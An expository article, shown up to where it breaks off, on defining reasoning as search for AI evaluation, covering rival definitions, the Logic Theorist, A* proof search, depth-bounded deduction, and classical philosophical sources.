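# Reasoning Defined as Search, and Its Use in Evaluating AI

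## What does it mean to define reasoning as search?

Reasoning ordinarily means drawing conclusions from information one already has. AI researchers need a working definition to decide what counts as reasoning in a machine. One proposal is that reasoning is a kind of search, a procedure that moves through intermediate steps, chooses each step based on the last, and stops when it reaches its goal. On this view, giving a correct answer straight from memory is not reasoning. The proposal matters mostly for testing because, if it is right, a score that counts correct answers measures reasoning mixed with other things in unknown proportions.

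Huang and Chang's *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, illustrates deduction (drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true) with a syllogism about whales. All mammals have kidneys and all whales are mammals, so all whales have kidneys. Suppose two students are asked whether whales have kidneys, and both say yes. One read it last week in a book on marine animals. The other has never read about the organs of whales, but infers the answer from knowing that whales are mammals and that mammals have kidneys. An examiner who sees only the answers cannot tell which student inferred it. Asking for their working is of limited help, because this syllogism is common in textbooks and the first student may have memorised it too.

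The same ambiguity arises with a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software then adds that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A model can therefore answer "Yes" to the whale question in a single forward pass, or it can first write a few sentences about mammals. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought. Huang and Chang describe two early ways of eliciting one: putting worked examples before the question, or adding "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models, a line that began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought unprompted because their developers trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). The broader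 term "trace" covers any visible record of intermediate steps, such as a chain of thought, a proof, or a log of the programs and web searches a model has run.

There is no dispute that these systems can answer hard questions. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reported that researchers were still sharply divided over whether "reasoning" is the right name for what such a model does.

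### The definition and its formal version

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose a definition of reasoning for people who design tests. They define it as the search for a connection between the concepts in the input and those in the output, through a chain of intermediate concepts, until the connection is established. In the whale example, "mammals" links "whales" to "kidneys". They take the word "search" from John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it must bring in other ideas between them to discover the agreement "which it searches". They distinguish reasoning from memorization and from what they call comprehension, which is getting the answer by learned association.

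Their formal version is short. Call the input x. The search passes through a series of states, where a state is what the search has established at a given point:

s_1 = f_1(x), s_2 = f_2(s_1), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1})

Each f is a transition, an operation that turns one state into the next. The system selects the transition at step t based on the state at step t − 1. After every step, the halting condition H takes the input and the current state and returns 1 if the goal has been reached. The search stops at the first step k for which H(x, s_k) = 1. Nwadike and colleagues mention web search and looking for a file on a computer as everyday examples. In these cases, the state is what the searcher knows so far, a transition refines the query or moves to another folder, and the search ends when the item is found.

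Here is a deduction long enough to show the parts moving. Suppose the input is a list of five facts and a question.

1. The Main flows into the Rhine.
2. The Neckar flows into the Rhine.
3. The Pegnitz flows into the Regnitz.
4. The Rhine flows into the North Sea.
5. The Regnitz flows into the Main.

To find out whether water from the Pegnitz reaches the North Sea, one can start at the Pegnitz and, at each step, look for the fact that begins with the place just reached.

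| Step | Fact chosen | State: the water reaches… | H (North Sea reached?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | the Regnitz | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | the Main | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | the Rhine | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | the North Sea | 1, stop |

So k = 4, and the answer is yes. The number of steps wasn't fixed in advance. If the question had been about the Main, the same procedure would have stopped after two steps.

The phrase "a connection between concepts" suggests that both ends are known at the start, which is true of yes-or-no questions but not of most others. If the question is "Which sea does the Pegnitz drain into?", the far end is unknown until the search reaches it. The formal version can handle this because it only needs a test that recognises a sea on arrival. As written, though, the definition describes only searches that succeed. If the question is whether the Pegnitz reaches the Danube, the search ends at the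 North Sea with H still at 0 and no fact left to apply. Letting H also return 1 when no fact on the list continues the chain would fix this, but much of what one would call the reasoning would then be part of the halting condition.

The definition does not require visible states, and Nwadike and colleagues accept that a search could run entirely inside a network. They want written traces because outsiders can inspect them as evidence, and they keep this separate from the question of what reasoning is.

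### Three claims in one word

People who call reasoning a search may mean any of three things, and many arguments about whether models "really" search come from confusing them.

The weakest claim is that reasoning involves several steps. Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow from one another, which also requires logical soundness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) requires less. It represents the reasoning of a model M as T, A = M(x, C), where the model takes a prompt x and a context C and outputs intermediate steps T along with an answer A. This describes only a format, so a model that first settled on "yes" and then wrote some unrelated sentences about rivers would fit it.

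Nwadike and colleagues make the stronger claim that taking several steps is not enough, and that both the choice of the next step and the stopping point must depend on the intermediate states. A program could solve the river list with the fixed instruction "apply fact 3, then 5, then 1, then 4, then say yes". It would take four steps, get the right answer and, on this list, pass through exactly the same states as the search in the table. If the list is shuffled, the script fails, but the search still works. Nwadike and colleagues also object to experiments that always give a model exactly three or exactly five steps, because fixing the number of steps in advance rules out search. A single run doesn't show whether the steps depend on the intermediate states, so testers have to change the input and check whether the steps change with it.

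The narrowest use of the word also requires that the system try alternatives and abandon them. In the river example, a system working upstream from the North Sea uses fact 4 to reach the Rhine, where the path forks because both the Main and the Neckar flow into it. If the system tries the Neckar first, it finds nothing on the list that flows into it, so it returns to the Rhine and follows the Main up through the Regnitz to the Pegnitz. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) describes something like this in a model that does its intermediate computation without writing it out. On multiple-choice questions, the model spread probability over several candidate answers, leaned towards one, and then either settled on it or, in 32% of cases, backed away. If reasoning required abandoned alternatives, the same model would be reasoning on about a third of the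 questions and doing something else on the rest, which seems an odd distinction.

The definition of Nwadike and colleagues does not require a choice between paths or any backtracking. The downstream walk involves neither, yet it satisfies every clause of the formal statement. Backtracking is allowed, because if the state includes a note of which branches have failed, going back to the Rhine is one more transition. Their own illustration makes this a little less clear. They describe someone solving a multiple-choice question about a flawed argument for early schooling as searching over plausible interpretations, which sounds like weighing alternatives. The formal statement is the better guide to what they are committed to.

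A system can also try alternatives without its steps depending on one another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, compare two systems that both fail at first and later give the same correct answer. One uses the reason for the failure to change the relevant part of its next proposal. The other keeps generating independent candidates until one succeeds. Both try alternatives and stop when a result passes, but only the first uses what it has found to decide what to do next, so only the first meets both halves of the definition. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models the same contrast mathematically to study when a series of attempts, each conditioned on the failures before it, beats independent sampling.

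"Search" is best used to mean a process whose steps and stopping point depend on what has been found so far. "Search with backtracking" is clearer when the claim is that the process also abandons alternatives.

### What rival definitions let in and keep out

Most research on language models uses a looser definition. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". They require a process but set no minimum number of steps and don't specify how it stops. A person who hears "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" and immediately concludes that the match is off has reasoned by this definition. Nwadike and colleagues would ask whether the person went through any chain of intermediate concepts. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) goes further and counts intuitive judgments driven by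 bias and rules of thumb as informal reasoning. The search definition is meant to exclude much of this.

Højer (2025) criticizes this looseness in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. The paper cites Huang and Chang's survey, which defines reasoning as thinking about something "in a logical and systematic way" but then admits an informal variety that relies on intuition and common sense. Højer concludes that the term has no clear meaning in the field, and suggests looking at what researchers actually measure, which is mostly consistency. A consistent model's next-token probabilities should shift by no more than some small amount ε when a problem is reworded without changing its logic. The model should also give a conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, with δ again small, if that conclusion follows from the premises by a rule of logic.

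Consistency and search can each occur without the other. The student who remembers that whales have kidneys, and says so however one phrases the question, is perfectly consistent but has not searched. A solver that works through the river list step by step is searching, but it is inconsistent if it makes mistakes when the rivers have unfamiliar names. Højer does not want to call even perfect consistency "reasoning" and proposes "inference" instead, in the statistical sense of prediction from data. Højer argues that training rewards a model for matching likely text and that nothing in training enforces logic.

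Højer is right that the training objective doesn't guarantee logical consistency and that models do violate it. But Højer also relies on the fact that one can describe a language model as a Markov process, meaning that what comes next depends only on the current state, here the text in the model's window. This cannot settle the matter, because the walk down the river list is also a Markov process, with each step depending only on the river just reached. A system can therefore be a Markov process and still search in the sense Nwadike and colleagues intend.

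The most serious rival definition comes from *Beyond Reasoning Zombies* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2025), which defines reasoning as the exact application of rules. A state consists of current beliefs, the evidence so far and the available rules. A move to the next state is valid if and only if it comes from applying one of those rules to the contents of the current state, and a single such step is enough to count as reasoning. The paper's informal definition includes "selecting and applying" rules, but its formal definition assigns both selection and the stopping rule to the "reasoner", the goal-directed system that carries out the reasoning. Lawrence and Maasch therefore exclude from reasoning the two things that, for Nwadike and colleagues, make a process a search. Their slides from a machine-learning conference in July 2026, *What is AI reasoning?* (Lawrence and Maasch, 2026), repeat that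 even random selection may be perfectly reasonable.

The two definitions classify solvers of the river list in nearly opposite ways. By Lawrence and Maasch's definition, the fixed script that applies facts 3, 5, 1 and 4 is valid reasoning because it applies each fact exactly. So is a program that picks applicable facts at random and never gets near an answer, though neither program is searching. A solver that picks each fact according to its current position and stops at the sea is searching, even if it applies the facts only approximately and sends the water down the wrong river about once in a hundred steps. Nwadike and colleagues would call it a reasoner that sometimes takes invalid steps, and would measure the errors separately. Lawrence and Maasch would call it an imitation, because they require rules to operate exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". Language models,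 whose steps come from learned probabilities, look much more like this solver than like the script, so the choice of definition could decide whether they count as reasoners before anyone runs a test.

Whether a system meets the standard of exactness, however, depends on which rules one names. Lawrence and Maasch show that a simple text predictor, one that counts which word most often follows which, meets their definition because it applies the rules of probability exactly, whether or not its sentences are true. A program that answers "4" to every question also meets the definition. They grant that fitting the definition is "not necessarily meaningful in itself" and ask researchers to say which rules they have in mind. The search definition has a similar weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as a state and what the halting condition is.

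For deduction, the two accounts serve different purposes. The rules of logic define which steps are permitted. At almost any point in a proof, many steps are permitted but most are useless, and the rules do not specify which one to take next.

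## How is a proof found by search?

In 1955, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon took on the problem of choosing the next step when they began designing the Logic Theorist, a program to prove theorems in logic. Some people regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. Its theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from a few axioms (statements accepted without proof). The chapter that supplied the theorems covers propositional logic, which deals with how "not", "or" and "if … then" combine whole statements.

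### The Logic Theorist

The program starts from the theorem and works back towards statements it already has, like the upstream walk from the North Sea in the river example. Its simplest method is substitution. Here p → q means "if p then q", which *Principia* treats as shorthand for "not-p or q". Axiom 1.2 is (p or p) → p. Replacing p with not-p gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p, which in the shorthand is (p → not-p) → not-p. This is theorem 2.01, so its proof takes one step.

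When substitution fails, the program turns to a subproblem. To prove q, it can look for a known statement p → q and then try to prove p. To prove p → r, it can look for a known p → q and then try to prove q → r. For example, to prove theorem 2.08, p → p, the program can pick theorem 2.07, p → (p or p). It then has to prove (p or p) → p, which is axiom 1.2, so the proof is finished. But the program could instead pick p → (q or p), which axiom 1.3 supplies. It would then have to prove (q or p) → p, which is false whenever q is true and p is false. The program would have to give up that subproblem and try another, so the method is a search with backtracking.

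Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe three experiments on the JOHNNIAC, a computer at the RAND Corporation. In the first, they gave the Logic Theorist the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. It proved 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute, most of the rest took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. An exhaustive search of all possibilities, the main alternative they had devised, would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

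The other two experiments changed what the program had in memory. Theorem 2.12 is p → not-not-p. With the earlier theorems stored, the program proved it in one step, which took about ten seconds. One substitution is enough, because replacing p with not-p in theorem 2.11, "p or not-p", gives "not-p or not-not-p". When Newell and colleagues removed the earlier theorems, the program failed. When they put back only theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof after fifteen minutes. The program therefore proved the same theorem by something close to recall or by a long search, depending on what it had stored, much like the two students in the example of the whale's kidneys.

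The JOHNNIAC version, which produced its first proof in August 1956, proved the 38 theorems. The version before it existed only on paper, and Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students carried out its instructions by hand. Moews and Shrager (2026) report in *Executable Archaeology* that when Moews ran this earlier version on a computer, probably for the first time, it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. The difference between 38 and 40 means little, since Moews had to repair the code first (one routine could go on substituting forever) and the time and memory limits of the JOHNNIAC runs seem to be lost. Accounts of the original experiment also differ on which theorems the program could use in its proofs. Newell and colleagues write that it could use those it had already proved, whereas Moews and Shrager, following a 1957 report on the same runs, let the program use every preceding theorem,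 including those it had failed to prove.

As first published, the Logic Theorist also had no way to print a proof. It could report that a proof existed, but Moews had to add instructions to record the steps and write a separate program to put them together. The JOHNNIAC version could print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, and Newell and colleagues compared this printout to a person thinking aloud. They noted that, unlike with a person, they could determine exactly how the printout corresponded to the process inside the machine, which nobody can yet do for a language model's chain of thought.

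Around the same time, the program found a shorter proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*. This proof is better evidence of search than the count of 38, because nobody had put it into the program's memory.

### The heuristic search hypothesis

After two decades of work on such programs, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed a general law, the heuristic search hypothesis, in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976. They proposed that any system that stores and manipulates symbols solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". They counted both computers and people as such systems. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which structure to generate next.

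They describe a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. For the equation 5X + 3 = 2X + 15, the test is whether a number makes both sides equal. A crude generator tries 0, 1, 2 and 3 before reaching 4, which passes. A better generator compares the current equation with the form "X = a number" and removes the differences. It subtracts 2X from both sides to get 3X + 3 = 15, subtracts 3 to get 3X = 12, then divides by 3 to get X = 4.

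The test serves as the halting condition in the definition by Nwadike and colleagues. The better generator supplies the transitions, since each change depends on the result of the previous one. Newell and Simon call the algebra a search even though it contains no errors and never branches. They were using the word in the broad sense, which doesn't require backtracking, fifty years before the current argument about language models.

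Most problems do branch. If every state allows B next steps and the solution lies D steps away, there are about B^D paths, so ten choices at each of six steps give a million paths. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes searched trees of that size, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, because a system that knows enough goes almost straight to the goal. They suggested that experts can sometimes recognise a position instead of searching from it. This matters when scoring models on their steps, because a long trace may come from a hard problem or from a model that chose its steps badly.

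This hypothesis also differs from the definition because it is an empirical claim about how problem solvers work. Newell and Simon compared it to the germ theory of disease, which is useful even though many diseases have other causes. Someone could refute the hypothesis by building a good problem solver that doesn't search. If reasoning is search by definition, we would have to say that this machine solves problems without reasoning, and the definition would stand. The success of the early programs supports the hypothesis, at least for theorem proving and puzzles, but it can't settle how people ought to use the word "reasoning".

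### Facts, rules and chaining

The Logic Theorist's expressions are awkward to follow by hand. Much current work uses a simpler format, the logic program, which *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of facts and rules. Each rule has one or more premises and a single conclusion. Rules can contain variables, as in "any parent of an ancestor of Z is also an ancestor of Z", where Z can be anyone, but letters that stand for whole statements are enough to show how the search works.

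Suppose the facts are a and b, the goal is g, and there are eight rules:

1. a gives c
2. c gives d
3. b gives e
4. e gives f
5. d and f together give g
6. a gives h
7. h gives i
8. i gives j

The most direct method is forward chaining. Start with the set of known facts, call it I, and apply every rule whose premises are all in I:

T(I) = I together with every c for which some rule "b_1, …, b_K gives c" has b_1, …, b_K in I

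Then apply T to the result, and repeat until nothing new appears. The final set contains everything that follows from the program.

| Round | New conclusions | Inferences so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, e, h | 3 |
| 2 | d, f, i | 6 |
| 3 | g, j | 8 |
| 4 | none | 8, stop |

Exhaustive chaining makes eight inferences, but the proof of g needs only the five that derive c, d, e, f and g. The inferences to h, i and j are valid but contribute nothing to the proof, and a program with a thousand such branches would spend nearly all its time on them. The goal does not affect which rule the method applies.

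### What A* saves

A* search, which dates from 1968, brings the goal in. It keeps a priority queue, a waiting list from which the program always takes the item with the lowest number. Opedal and colleagues extend it to rules with several premises. The number for an item x is

f(x) = w(x) + h(x)

where w is the distance already covered and h is an estimate of the distance that remains. (These are functions, and have nothing to do with the facts f and h in the example.) Facts have w = 0, and a conclusion has a w one greater than the largest w among its premises, so w measures the depth of the proof so far. The goal g has depth 3.

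Suppose the estimates are exact. Then a and b are three steps from the goal, c and e are two, and d and f are one. The conclusions h, i and j never lead to g, so their estimates are infinite. The run goes as follows, with ties going to the item that joined the queue first.

| Item taken | w + estimate | Conclusions added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 + 3 | c, h |
| b | 0 + 3 | e |
| c | 1 + 2 | d |
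| e | 1 + 2 | f |
| d | 2 + 1 | none, since rule 5 also needs f |
| f | 2 + 1 | g |
| g | 3 + 0 | goal reached, stop |

That makes six inferences instead of eight. The program still derives h, because when it takes a from the queue it applies every rule that a makes usable. But h then stays at the back of the queue, so the program never derives i or j. If the estimate is zero for everything, A* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method that explores evenly in all directions. In this example, Dijkstra's algorithm makes all eight inferences before it takes g from the queue.

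Exact estimates are rarely available, because computing them usually means solving the problem first. Relaxing the rules gives an estimate that takes less computation. Opedal and colleagues do this by assuming that any single premise is enough to trigger a rule. If the program above had a further rule, "a and k give g", with no way to prove k, this estimate would put a one step from the goal when the true distance is three. Such an underestimate can waste effort during the search but can't make the answer wrong.

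An estimate that is too high can make the program return a longer proof than necessary. If we add the rule "j gives g", there is a second proof, of depth 4, through h, i and j. Suppose the estimate for d is 5 when the true distance is 1. Then d gets priority 2 + 5 = 7, while every item on the second route has priority 4. The program follows the second route to g and stops without taking d from the queue, although the proof through d has depth 3. A* therefore requires that the estimate never exceed the true remaining distance. Under a slightly stronger condition, that the priority never falls along a path, no algorithm with the same information can prove the goal by taking fewer items from the queue.

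"Shortest" here means shallowest. The route through j is deeper than the original proof, but it takes four inferences instead of five, so it would be the shorter proof if we counted inferences. Opedal and colleagues discuss both measures and choose depth. Anyone designing a test that marks a model down for inefficient proofs also has to choose between them.

### Deductions that need cases

The rules in the example are propositional Horn rules, which join their premises with "and" and have one conclusion. A program can find everything that follows from such rules and the given facts in linear time, which is time proportional to their total length. It keeps a count of the premises each rule is still missing. The count for rule 5 starts at 2, drops to 1 when d is known, and reaches 0 when f is known, at which point the rule fires. The time is linear because the program touches each premise of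 each rule at most once.

A program that draws conclusions from Horn rules never has to retract them, so it never has to backtrack. It may waste time on h, i and j, and search saves effort by avoiding them, but if the program keeps going it will reach g whatever order it chooses.

Chaining alone can fail when a premise contains "or". Suppose one knows that a or b is true, that a gives g, and that b gives g. The goal g follows, but chaining can't begin because neither a nor b is known. The proof needs a case split, in which one supposes a and derives g, then drops that supposition, supposes b, and derives g again.

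When case splits interact, the number of cases multiplies, so k two-way splits can give 2^k cases. Suppose a host has twenty guests, two tables and a list of rules such as "Ann, Ben and Carla must not all sit at the same table". The simplest way to prove that no seating obeys every rule is to check all 2^20, or 1,048,576, seatings. With forty guests there are more than a trillion. A good program does much better on most lists, because one clash among three guests rules out many seatings at once, but it still has to place guests provisionally and undo the placements that fail.

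The number of cases doesn't always double with each two-way split. If a or b is true and each implies c, the reasoner can establish c and continue without tracking which of the two was true. Ten splits of this kind take twenty short cases in all, compared with 1,024 if every combination has to be handled separately.

No known method avoids exponential growth on every problem of propositional deduction. Whether some method could solve all such problems in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) is the P versus NP question. Most complexity theorists expect that no such method exists, but the question is still open, so hard deductions are not known to need exponential time.

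### Measuring the depth of a deduction

*The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009) proposes grading deductions by how much case-splitting they need. The paper starts from a philosophical puzzle. Mathematicians learn things by proving them, but on a standard view the premises already contain the information in a valid conclusion, so deduction should never tell anyone anything new.

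Their answer depends on what they call virtual information, which is information that the premises do not contain but that the reasoner must temporarily suppose to reach the conclusion. The supposition "a is true" in the case split above is an example. At the lowest level of their hierarchy, the reasoner may not use any virtual information. This level includes ordinary chaining and steps such as concluding b from "a or b" and "not a". A computer can decide what follows at this level in quadratic time, so doubling the length of the problem multiplies the work by about four.

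Higher levels allow suppositions inside suppositions. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) defines depth k as allowing at most k nested hypothetical steps. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, trace each such step to the principle that every statement is either true or false, so each step means picking a statement and working out what follows if it is true and if it is false. At any fixed depth, problems can be solved in polynomial time, but the computation required rises with k, and only the whole series of depths captures all of classical propositional logic.

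The a-to-g example and the river list have depth 0 by this measure, and the deduction from "a or b" has depth 1. For depth 2, suppose "a or b" and "c or d" are both true, and g follows from any pair made up of one letter from each. Knowing a alone does not give g, so the split on "c or d" has to happen inside the split on "a or b". The ten splits that close one at a time have depth 1 because none sits inside another. Nested splits make the cases multiply, so depth measures nesting rather than the total number of splits.

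However, depth depends on how the problem is written down. Newell and Simon discuss a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off, and ask whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements leads to a hopeless number of cases. But the two missing corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the covering is impossible, and the proof doesn't require trying any arrangements. A model that gets this problem right in three lines may have searched very little, or it may have searched for a better description of the problem, which depth doesn't measure.

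Depth is still useful for describing tests. A benchmark made only of Horn rules can test whether a model chains correctly and whether it wastes steps, but not whether it handles nested suppositions, because none of its problems require them.

### Training small models on A* traces

Opedal and colleagues tested whether language models can learn to write proofs in the order in which A* finds them. They used two small models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, with about one billion and three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two sets of problems. The first, ProofWriter, consists of facts and rules in simple English. They kept only provable goals whose shortest proof had depth 3 or more, which left 9,207 problems for training and 2,615 for testing. The second, DeepRD, has deeper proofs, from 5 to 10 steps, and four to eight branches leading away from a single starting fact.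 They generated 2,000 DeepRD problems for training and 500 for testing.

The models first learned to imitate search traces in English, in which every step names its premises, the rule and the conclusion. Separate runs used traces from Dijkstra's algorithm, from A* with the relaxed estimate, and from A* with the exact distance. The models were then trained by reinforcement learning with one of four rewards. All four gave 0 for a failed proof. The simplest gave 1 for any correct proof, while the other three scaled the reward by the proof's efficiency, measured by the number of steps or by A* priorities. For the A* rewards, let X be the sum of the priorities of the items the model used as premises, and X₀ the same sum for A*'s own trace. The reward for a correct proof is 2^(1 − X/X₀), so a proof with twice A*'s total gets half the reward of one that matches it.

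A program checked each written step against the rules, and a proof that relied on a wrong step scored zero. Because the proof is itself the answer, a model cannot reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Efficiency is measured only for correct proofs, and is the number of steps in the shortest proof divided by the number the model wrote. In the a-to-g example, exhaustive chaining would score 5/8, or 62.5%, and the A* run 5/6, or about 83%. A second version of the measure counts only items that serve as premises. The A* run scores 100% on this version because it derives h but never uses it.

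| Model on ProofWriter | Preparation | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | examples in the prompt | about 0% | – |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | A* training, best results | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | examples in the prompt | 79.6% | 94.3% |

The gain from training is very large, and the small model outperforms DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model from 2025. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had only a few examples in its prompt, while the Llama models trained on thousands of problems of exactly this type. The comparison shows that a small model can learn this kind of proof well, but gives little reason to think the small model reasons better on other tasks. It also doesn't test case splits, because these logic programs never require them.

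It is also unclear how much the trained models search. On ProofWriter, an efficiency of 97.5% means that the trace is nearly as short as the shortest proof and shows hardly any exploration. The traces leave out the values of w and h, so if a model estimates distances at all, it does so inside the network. The models may have learned to judge which rule brings them closer to the goal, or they may have picked up regularities in how these puzzles are built. Either would produce short, correct proofs on test problems of the same kind.

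In reinforcement learning on ProofWriter, the plain correctness reward produced the most accurate models, while the other rewards produced more efficient ones. The step-count reward did best when efficiency meant few written steps, and the A* rewards did best when it meant few premises used. The best accuracy and the best efficiency in the table may therefore come from different trained models.

The conflict was sharper on DeepRD, where imitating A* with exact distances produced efficient proofs but poor accuracy. Imitating Dijkstra's wasteful traces produced the most accurate models of this first stage. Opedal and colleagues think that exact distances are hard to learn when the search space is large. This seems plausible, because a trace based on exact distances shows which branch to take but not how to work that out, whereas Dijkstra's method reaches the goal without that information. Some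 of the apparent efficiency may also come from selection, because efficiency is measured only on the problems a model solves.

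## Must deduction take several explicit steps?

The Logic Theorist needed only one substitution to prove theorem 2.01. That is a deduction by textbook standards, but it hardly looks like a search through intermediate steps. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning throughout as multi-step computation. Their formal version is more permissive, because it allows a search to reach its goal at k = 1. But a search that short has no intermediate result for the next choice to depend on, and they regard that dependence as the defining feature of search.

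To support the definition, they cite thinkers from Aristotle to Kant who, they argue, all drew the same contrast between grasping something at once and working it out. They match the first with comprehension, their term for answering by learned association, and the second with reasoning. The original texts do contain a contrast of this kind, but it is much less clear that these thinkers regarded immediate insight as association.

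### What Locke, Descartes and Aristotle wrote

The word "search" comes from a sentence in *Of the Degrees of our Knowledge*, a chapter in Book IV of Locke's *Essay*. Locke writes there that the mind discovers the agreement of two ideas "by the intervention of other ideas (one or more, as it happens)". Nwadike and colleagues leave out the words in brackets, which allow a single intermediate idea to be enough, as when "mammals" connects whales with kidneys. The omission hides this difficulty, but it also removes "as it happens", which suits their definition well because it suggests that the number of ideas varies with the case.

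Locke's example is the theorem that the three angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. Nobody can see this by comparing the two directly, so the mind has to find other angles that are equal to both. The usual proof starts with a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. Copies of the two base angles then appear on either side of the top angle, and the three together make a straight line, which is two right angles. Thinking of the extra line takes much more ingenuity than following the proof once the line is there.

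A later chapter of Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* names these two abilities. Sagacity is the ability to find the intermediate ideas, and illation, his word for inference, is the ability to perceive the connection between each idea and the next. He counts both as parts of reason, though he ranks discovery highest and says that following another person's demonstration differs from finding it first. For Locke, a student who follows the triangle proof and sees why each step holds is exercising reason, even without having chosen any of the steps. The search definition covers sagacity but does not count what this student does as reasoning.

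Locke also makes intuition a part of reasoning. The mind must be able to see directly that each link in a demonstration holds, because otherwise that link would need its own proof, with a further idea in between. He means the kind of intuition that tells people three is more than two, and he thinks no knowledge is more certain. He also describes something closer to learned association, but as a failure. He says that someone who jumps to a conclusion without viewing the connections has only "shown a willingness to have it be". Intuition therefore doesn't match comprehension in Locke's account, though he agrees that most knowledge requires intermediate ideas.

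Descartes gives the multi-step view its best support. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (c. 1628), he distinguishes deduction from intuition because deduction involves movement or succession. He compares it to a long chain, where a person knows that the last link is connected to the first by going along the links in turn and remembering that each one joins the next. But in the same passage he says that a conclusion drawn directly from first principles can count as known by intuition or by deduction, depending on how one looks at it, and that only remote conclusions have to come by deduction.

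He also tells the reader to make the succession of steps disappear as far as possible. Suppose someone has learnt how magnitude A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E. Descartes recommends running through these relations repeatedly, until one passes from the first to the last so quickly that one seems to see the whole at once. He thought this practice made a deduction better by making it more certain, since a long chain depends on memory, which is weak. After enough practice, no step depends on what turns up along the way. The run then resembles the fixed script that applied facts 3, 5, 1 and 4 to the river list, which Nwadike and colleagues would not call a search.

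Descartes's advice on finding the best anagram of a name would have served Nwadike and colleagues better than the passages they quote. He recommends trying the arrangements in a fixed order, so that none is repeated, and sorting them into classes, so that it is clear where a solution is most likely to be found. This is heuristic search, described more than three centuries before the Logic Theorist. However, Descartes classifies the method as "enumeration" and calls such puzzles ingenious trivialities.

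A syllogism in Aristotle's logic depends on a middle term that links the other two, as "mammal" does in the whale syllogism. In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle defines quick wit as the ability to hit on the middle term instantaneously. In his example, a man notices that the moon's bright side always faces the sun and grasps at once that the moon gets its light from the sun. Aristotle then sets this out as a syllogism with "lighted from the sun" as the middle term. The man uses an intermediate concept but doesn't work through a series of candidates to find it, or at least he isn't aware of doing so. This is an imperfect counterexample, because the man already knew the conclusion and was finding the reason for it.

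At the end of the same work, Aristotle argues that demonstration has to start from premises that nobody can demonstrate but that people grasp by intuition. People reach these premises gradually, as perceptions leave memories, many memories of the same thing make up an experience, and general concepts form from experience. This sounds like learning from examples, so the comparison with comprehension works better for Aristotle than for Locke or Descartes. But Aristotle holds that intuition is always true, which nobody would say of learned association. He is also explaining where premises come from, not how someone could reach a conclusion without deducing it.

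### The argument from single steps

The three texts allow for very short deductions. Suppose a woman remembers that it rained last night and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. She concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this pattern, from p and "if p then q" to q, modus ponens. Her conclusion must be true if her premises are, so she has made a deduction in one step.

A defender of the search definition can reply that a single step is only part of reasoning, and that "reasoning" refers to the whole sequence. This reply is consistent, but it makes what counts as reasoning depend on how the steps are counted. For example, modus tollens is the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". In a logical system with a rule for this inference, it takes one step. In a system without that rule, one can suppose p, derive q, find that this contradicts "not q", and reject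 the supposition. The premises and conclusion are the same in both systems, and only the basic rules differ. Requiring several steps therefore means little unless the definition also specifies which steps are basic.

One might instead say that every apparent single step has further steps hidden inside it, which a careful reasoner would spell out. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 where this leads, in a short dialogue called *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

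- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still won't accept Z. So Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, which adds D to the list. When the narrator comes back months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

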